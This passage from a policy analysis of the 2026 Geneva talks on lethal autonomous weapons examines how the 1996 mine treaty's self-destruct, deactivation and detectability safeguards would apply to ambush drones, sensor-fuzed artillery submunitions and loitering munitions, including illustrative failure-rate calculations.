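It is unclear from the debates whether the adopted report contains the self-destruct clause. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, so a clause in Thursday's draft may have been removed by Friday night. Even if the report kept the December wording unchanged, the clause would have no deadline, no failure rate and no required back-up.

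Another deleted paragraph more closely resembled the treaties that ban weapons outright. In the December version, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. They could keep only the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, an exception similar to the one for training in the Ottawa Convention. The chair cut the paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, and he thought "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

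The September text is stricter than the mine rules on one point. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted definition, which covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The chair put on record that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. Under the "primarily designed" test in Amended Protocol II, a state can describe a mine that kills people as an anti-vehicle mine and so keep it under the looser rule. The new definition rules out that argument, although the paper notes that it may also cover sensors and networks that only contribute to targeting.

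### Limits on targets as well as time

The ICRC considers limits on time and area necessary but not sufficient. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft elements a strong basis for negotiations but proposed two additions.

The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's wording would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase is almost identical to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in Amended Protocol II, though the paper does not cite the protocol. The ICRC used the protocol's description of the weapon but preferred a total ban, as in the Ottawa Convention. It argued that it was difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant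 risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

The second addition was to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A short time limit makes such a change less likely but cannot rule it out. A tank remains a military object throughout the mission, so the mission's length matters less.

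Opponents of new law argue that IHL already covers these weapons. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new legally binding instruments on these grounds. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States took the opposite position on mines in 1996, when it wanted stricter rules than the other parties would accept.

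Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" was not a new legal standard. It also maintained that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It said the paragraphs worded with "must" restated existing obligations, and it listed examples. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include the measures paragraph, which is consistent with the view that this paragraph remained a recommendation.

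Campaigners thought the report was too weak but wanted negotiations to begin. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had opened the final week with an event titled "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", according to UNODA's meeting page (2026).

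### The November 2026 mandate

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But a mandate requires consensus among the CCW's 128 parties.

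Before the conference, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a group of seven countries had wanted a draft protocol a year earlier. The word "protocol" mattered because a CCW protocol binds the states that join it, as Amended Protocol II does.

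The conference kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a binding text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The experts are to develop an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

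## Testing the safeguards on three weapons

Diplomats have until 2028 to decide what limits on autonomous weapons should require. This section considers how much the 1996 safeguards could do for three weapons, each less like a mine than the one before: a drone that waits beside a road, an artillery shell whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles, and a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by striking it. The questions in each case are what ends the weapon's operation, what a failed mechanism leaves behind, and whether an outsider could test it.

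### Drones that wait beside a road

Russian and Ukrainian troops both land small explosive drones on or beside roads and leave them there. In June 2025 a Ukrainian buggy ran into one and set it off, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine faces Russia's new mine-laying drone strategy* (2025). Such drones look alike on the ground, but their triggers differ:

- An operator: someone watches the road and activates the drone when a target comes into range, as Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* described in October 2025. By early 2026 Russian forces were using versions on fibre-optic cable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).
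- A proximity sensor or a clock: Ukrainian soldiers found more than 15 Russian drones on roads in three days, some with the target sensor of the POM-2 anti-personnel mine and others with time-delay fuzes (Militarnyi's *Russians Use "Flying Mines" Based on FPV Drones for Remote Mining*).
- A magnetic fuze: the Ukrainian version reacts to passing vehicles, to soldiers carrying weapons or body armour, and to anyone who moves it, according to Trench Art's *Johnny Fuses Turn Tiny Drones Into Flying Mines*.
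- A microphone: in August 2026 the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russian drones were hiding out of drivers' sight and listening for traffic, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Транспорт ловлять на слух. РФ застосовує нову тактику з дронами на фронті* (2026).

A landed drone with a proximity sensor meets the treaty's definition of a mine, since it lies on the ground and a person or vehicle sets it off by coming near. The definition makes no exception for munitions that can fly, but it does not cover a drone that an operator triggers. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* also regulates "other devices" that work by remote control or after a lapse of time, but only if someone emplaced them manually. A drone that flew to its position probably does not meet that condition, so the protocol may not cover operator-triggered and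 time-fuzed drones.

The microphone drone is the hardest to classify, because Beskrestnov did not specify whether an operator or the drone's own software launches the attack. It is a mine if the noise of a truck makes it explode where it lies, but closer to an autonomous weapon if the noise makes it take off and chase the truck without an operator. Ukraine may also have the simpler kind. The Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov claimed in November 2026 that Ukrainian drones lying on roads explode when a microphone or motion sensor detects a person or vehicle, according to *Эксперт рассказал о новой тактике ВСУ с "дронами-ждунами"* (Zakharova, 2026), an article on a Russian state television site.

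Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Amended Protocol II, so the classification affects their legal obligations. A drone with a POM-2 sensor is hard to classify as anything but an anti-personnel mine. A lawyer could dispute whether it is "remotely delivered", because the treaty's wording covers mines dropped from an aircraft and this mine is itself an aircraft. But winning that argument would help the user little, since other anti-personnel mines need either the same mechanisms as remotely delivered ones or a fenced perimeter, and nobody can fence a road behind enemy lines.

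The dispute matters more for an anti-vehicle drone because a mine that is not remotely delivered is not covered even by the soft rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. The magnetic fuze makes this gap easy to exploit because it reacts to both a truck and a soldier with a rifle, so its user can say that its primary purpose was to hit trucks.

An ambush drone can usually wait only until its battery runs out. If the fuze also runs on that battery, the drone has a crude form of self-deactivation that its builders may never have planned. Solar panels remove this safeguard, and Russian drones with cheap panels can wait indefinitely, according to Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025). A battery that recharges every morning is never irreversibly exhausted, so it doesn't count as self-deactivation under the treaty.

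A drone that fails leaves an explosive charge with an unknown trigger. Ukrainian clearance teams now find motion sensors, seismic sensors, touch activation and radio triggers, with no two devices the same, according to Euromaidan Press' *Every object is a maybe*. Some drones arm in two stages. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* describes footage of a Ukrainian ambush that displayed "ARMED" and then, during the pursuit, "BOMB ARMED". If the warhead arms only in pursuit, a drone whose battery dies in the grass should be safer to approach, but it may still be dangerous, since unarmed M85s exploded in a cement mixer.

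An outsider could take apart a captured drone and learn how it works, but would learn little about the next one, because soldiers assemble many of these weapons from whatever parts they have. A failure rate of 10% or 0.1% is meaningful only for a standard product from a production line.

### Shells that search for armoured vehicles

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over a target area. Each submunition spins as it falls and scans the ground with its sensors. If it detects something that matches an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. No human confirms the target, but the search ends within seconds, when the submunition reaches the ground.

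The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions. It leaves these shells out of its definition of a cluster munition, on the grounds that they avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. To qualify, a munition must meet all five criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
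- Each submunition's design lets it detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 bomblet that failed so often in Lebanon meets none of the five conditions. For example, it weighs only a few hundred grams and has no target sensor.

Unlike the 1996 mine rules, the exemption sets no deadline and no maximum failure rate. The cap on numbers partly makes up for that. A shell with 49 bomblets that fail 1% of the time leaves about one dud for every two shells, while a shell with two submunitions that fail 10% of the time leaves one for every five. Carrying fewer submunitions therefore reduces duds more here than making them ten times as reliable. The sensor requirement addresses the choice of target, which no timer can do, but it is weak because the "single target object" does not have to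 be military and the convention sets no limit on how often the sensor may be wrong.

A submunition that fails leaves a heavy explosive charge on or in the ground, though it is easier to see than a bomblet. The mechanisms can fail in this weapon too. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that some submunitions from American CBU-105 bombs used in Yemen had never separated from the canisters that were supposed to release them. The CBU-105 is a related bomb with forty smaller submunitions, and the exemption doesn't cover it.

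An outsider could test this weapon more easily than the other two. A state that owns the shells can fire them over an empty range, where every submunition has to rely on its self-destruct mechanism. That avoids the flaw in the Norwegian M85 tests, in which very few bomblets needed their self-destruct mechanism. If 300 submunitions from 150 shells all destroyed themselves, the testers could be about 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions was below 1%. They could also park buses and tractors on the range and count how often the submunitions attacked them. These tests would be expensive, but they wouldn't require access to the manufacturer's software.

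### Loitering munitions that choose their own targets

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), attacks radars. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists its range as 200 kilometres and its endurance as 9 hours. It flies to a set area, listens for radio frequencies that its operators specified before launch, and attacks a matching source without immediate supervision. IAI advertises it as "Fully Autonomous". A radar signal is a fairly narrow target profile, since few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar.

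A smaller version, the Mini Harpy, also carries cameras, so it can find targets that emit nothing. IAI's product page offers fully autonomous operation as an option and lists an endurance of at least 80 minutes, a 7-kilogram warhead and an "abort and re-attack capability", but no self-destruct function. IAI's brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), gives the endurance as 1 hour.

Public sources do not clearly establish whether loitering munitions destroy themselves when they find no target. Weapons Parade, a hobby site and therefore a weak source, reports that the Harpy does so when its fuel runs out. For the Turkish Kargu, the trade publication Army Recognition lists a self-destruct function in *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead*, but the manufacturer's brochure, STM's *KARGU*, lists only mission abort and return home. Watts and Bode warn that information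 on these weapons is incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

Unlike the automatic mechanisms in the 1996 rules, an abort function also needs a working radio link. Another Turkish design, the Alpagut, runs both abort and self-destruction over its datalink, according to EDR Magazine's *IDEF 2025* (2025). If that link is the only way to trigger them, an enemy who jams it disables both.

A loitering munition runs out of fuel or battery power in less than 30 days, so a 30-day deadline would add nothing. But it still has to come down somewhere with its warhead. In Zaporizhzhia, where Russia has been testing autonomous attack drones, some failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting.

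An outsider could find out in a few flights how long a loitering munition stays up and whether it stops on time. Its target recognition is much harder to check, because the result depends on the scenery, the weather, the software version and the objects that pass underneath. A shell's sensor raises some of the same problems, but its search lasts seconds and its target profile doesn't change between missions.

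### What a time limit does and doesn't change

The figures in this example are invented. Fifty loitering munitions circle over an area with no real targets. Each meets two civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes 2% of the vehicles for targets. In half an hour each munition meets one vehicle, so the fifty munitions make about one wrong strike. In six hours each could meet twelve vehicles. The chance that a munition makes no error in twelve encounters is 0.98¹², or about 78%. The other 22% of the munitions, about 11, strike a civilian vehicle. The total is below 12, which is 2% of 600 encounters, because each munition can strike only once.

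| Case (invented figures) | Civilian vehicles per munition | Wrong strikes by 50 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, 2 vehicles an hour | 1 | about 1 |
| Six hours, 2 vehicles an hour | up to 12 | about 11 |
| Six hours, error rate halved to 1% | up to 12 | about 6 |
| Half an hour, 24 vehicles an hour | up to 12 | about 11 |
| Half-hour limit, but 10% of timers fail and those munitions fly for six hours | 1, or up to 12 | about 2 |

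The time limit reduces wrong strikes from 11 to 1 by reducing exposure, not by making the weapon better at telling a bus from a tank. Exposure also depends on traffic, so half an hour above a busy road can be as dangerous as six hours above a quiet one.

The last row assumes that the timers fail at the 10% rate the mine treaty allows. Five munitions that stay active past their time limit are enough to double the number of wrong strikes, so a failure rate that was tolerable for mines may be too high for a weapon that keeps searching for targets.

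The model assumes that errors are independent, but all fifty munitions would run the same software. If the software always mistook one type of van for a military vehicle, most missions might pass without an error, but several munitions might attack on the day a column of those vans drove through.

A time limit would also not have saved the three civilians whom a Russian drone killed near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because the drone was where its operators wanted it and had not been active for too long. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that the operators had sent it towards the station and that its software picked a target in the final stretch, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone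 failed to get round a building and exploded short of the target. The ICRC's proposed restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature would have ruled out propane tanks.

### Moving out of the permitted area

Unlike a mine, a loitering munition must track its position to stay inside a boundary. Janes lists a geofence, a software boundary that the weapon should not cross, as a standard feature of Viper, a small loitering munition that navigates by satellite and inertial sensors. Jamming can block the satellite signal. Spoofing, which feeds the receiver a false position, can be worse, because the weapon may leave its area without its software detecting a fault.

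Engineers have partial solutions to the loss of satellite navigation. Inertial sensors calculate a weapon's position from its own movements, without an outside signal, but their error grows with time. The drones in Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the terrain, which could keep them on course without satellites. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) claims "immunity to GNSS jamming" (jamming of satellite navigation) for the Harop, a larger relative of the Harpy.

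A timer is a useful backstop here because it limits how far the weapon can fly even when it is lost. The Kargu cruises at 72 kilometres an hour for up to 30 minutes, so in still air it cannot get more than 36 kilometres from its launch point. A ten-minute limit would reduce that to 12 kilometres. The Harpy can fly for 9 hours, so its endurance alone is far too loose a limit on distance.

States could also require a munition to stop attacking whenever its position estimate is too uncertain. That would protect civilians, but an enemy could then defeat a whole attack with a jammer, so armies have a strong reason to resist such a rule or to set a threshold that allows a lot of uncertainty.

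### Coming down with a warhead

A mine that destroys itself explodes in a minefield that the army should have recorded, but a munition that destroys itself in the air scatters debris over whatever is below. The Kargu's anti-personnel warhead alone contains 840 metal fragments. If the munition switches off instead, the warhead falls intact.

Unlike a mine, however, a flying weapon can travel to a chosen place to end its mission. The Harpy NG, a newer version, can ditch in an area its operators designate in advance, according to Watts and Bode. The Kargu can return home and land, which leaves nothing behind to clear. A rule for such weapons could therefore reserve self-destruction for cases where the weapon can neither return nor reach a designated ditching area. A munition that has a damaged engine or cannot determine its position may be unable to do either, so clearance teams would still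 have work. Paul Heslop, the UN's senior mine action adviser in Ukraine, recalled a drone that hit an apartment building at night without exploding. Responders evacuated the residents, made the drone safe and let everyone return within two hours, according to UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield* (2026).

### One fault in every weapon

Mines can share a bad batch of batteries, but software makes shared failures more extreme. Suppose that one fleet in ten has a fault that disables every timer, while all the timers in the other nine work. Averaged over many fleets, 10% of timers fail, as the mine rules allow at day 30. But in the invented example, the faulty fleet would make 11 wrong strikes instead of 1. Repeating the same test thousands of times may not reveal the fault if it appears only under conditions that the testers never tried.

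As with mines, the best protection is a second mechanism that works differently. A simple timer circuit, separate from the main computer, could cut power to the fuze after a set period whatever the software did. The circuit could not enforce a boundary or recognize a school bus, because both tasks need sensors and computation. Time limits are therefore the easiest of the proposed limits to protect against software faults, and limits on targets are the hardest.

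### Updates after certification

A mine keeps the timer it was built with, but an autonomous weapon's software can be changed. STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, advertises a radio-seeking sensor for it as "continuously upgradable based on customer requirements". An army could have a 30-minute limit certified and later install software that extends it or adds a new class of target. The Geneva draft's clause on mission parameters would not prevent this, because it restricts changes during a mission and the army would install the update between missions, with full human approval.

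Manufacturers could put the time limit in hardware that software updates cannot change. An inspector could check the rest of the software by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed version with that of the certified one, since any change to the code produces a different fingerprint. But this requires inspectors with access to the weapons, which the mine treaty never provided for. Banning updates would be a poor solution because they also repair faults. The United States, for example, cannot send a correction to the mines it made in the 1990s.

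### Finding and identifying what is left

The detectability rule for anti-personnel mines, with its standard of 8 grammes of iron, works without power and without anyone's cooperation after the war. Most crashed drones would pass it easily because they contain motors, wiring and a battery. Ukrainian soldiers have located Russian "flying mines" by the squeak of their electronics, according to Militarnyi. But clearance teams often don't know what triggers a device, whether it is armed, or whether it still has power.

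Permanent markings that identify the fuze and warhead would help, as would a visible sign that the weapon is safe. The 2003 CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war requires its parties to record the explosive munitions they use, as far as practicable, and to share that information after the fighting ends. It does not require drones to carry a label that someone unfamiliar with the weapon could understand.

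Logs can also show why a weapon attacked. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed something similar in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. States would keep tamper-proof records of each engagement, which inspectors could later use to verify that a human had made the decision. The drones in Zaporizhzhia show that the hardware can hold useful evidence. Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images and target categories because the computer was not encrypted. An army could hide this information by encrypting it, so a rule on logs would also have to settle who holds the key and when they must hand it over.

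No one in the Geneva talks seems to be sponsoring recovery beacons. A radio beacon could reveal a weapon to the enemy during the fighting, and its battery may be dead by the time a clearance team arrives. A beacon that transmitted only after the mission would reduce the military objection. A passive reflector, or a tag that responds to a searcher's signal, would need no battery and would come closest to the 1996 requirement that anti-personnel mines be as detectable as 8 grammes of iron.
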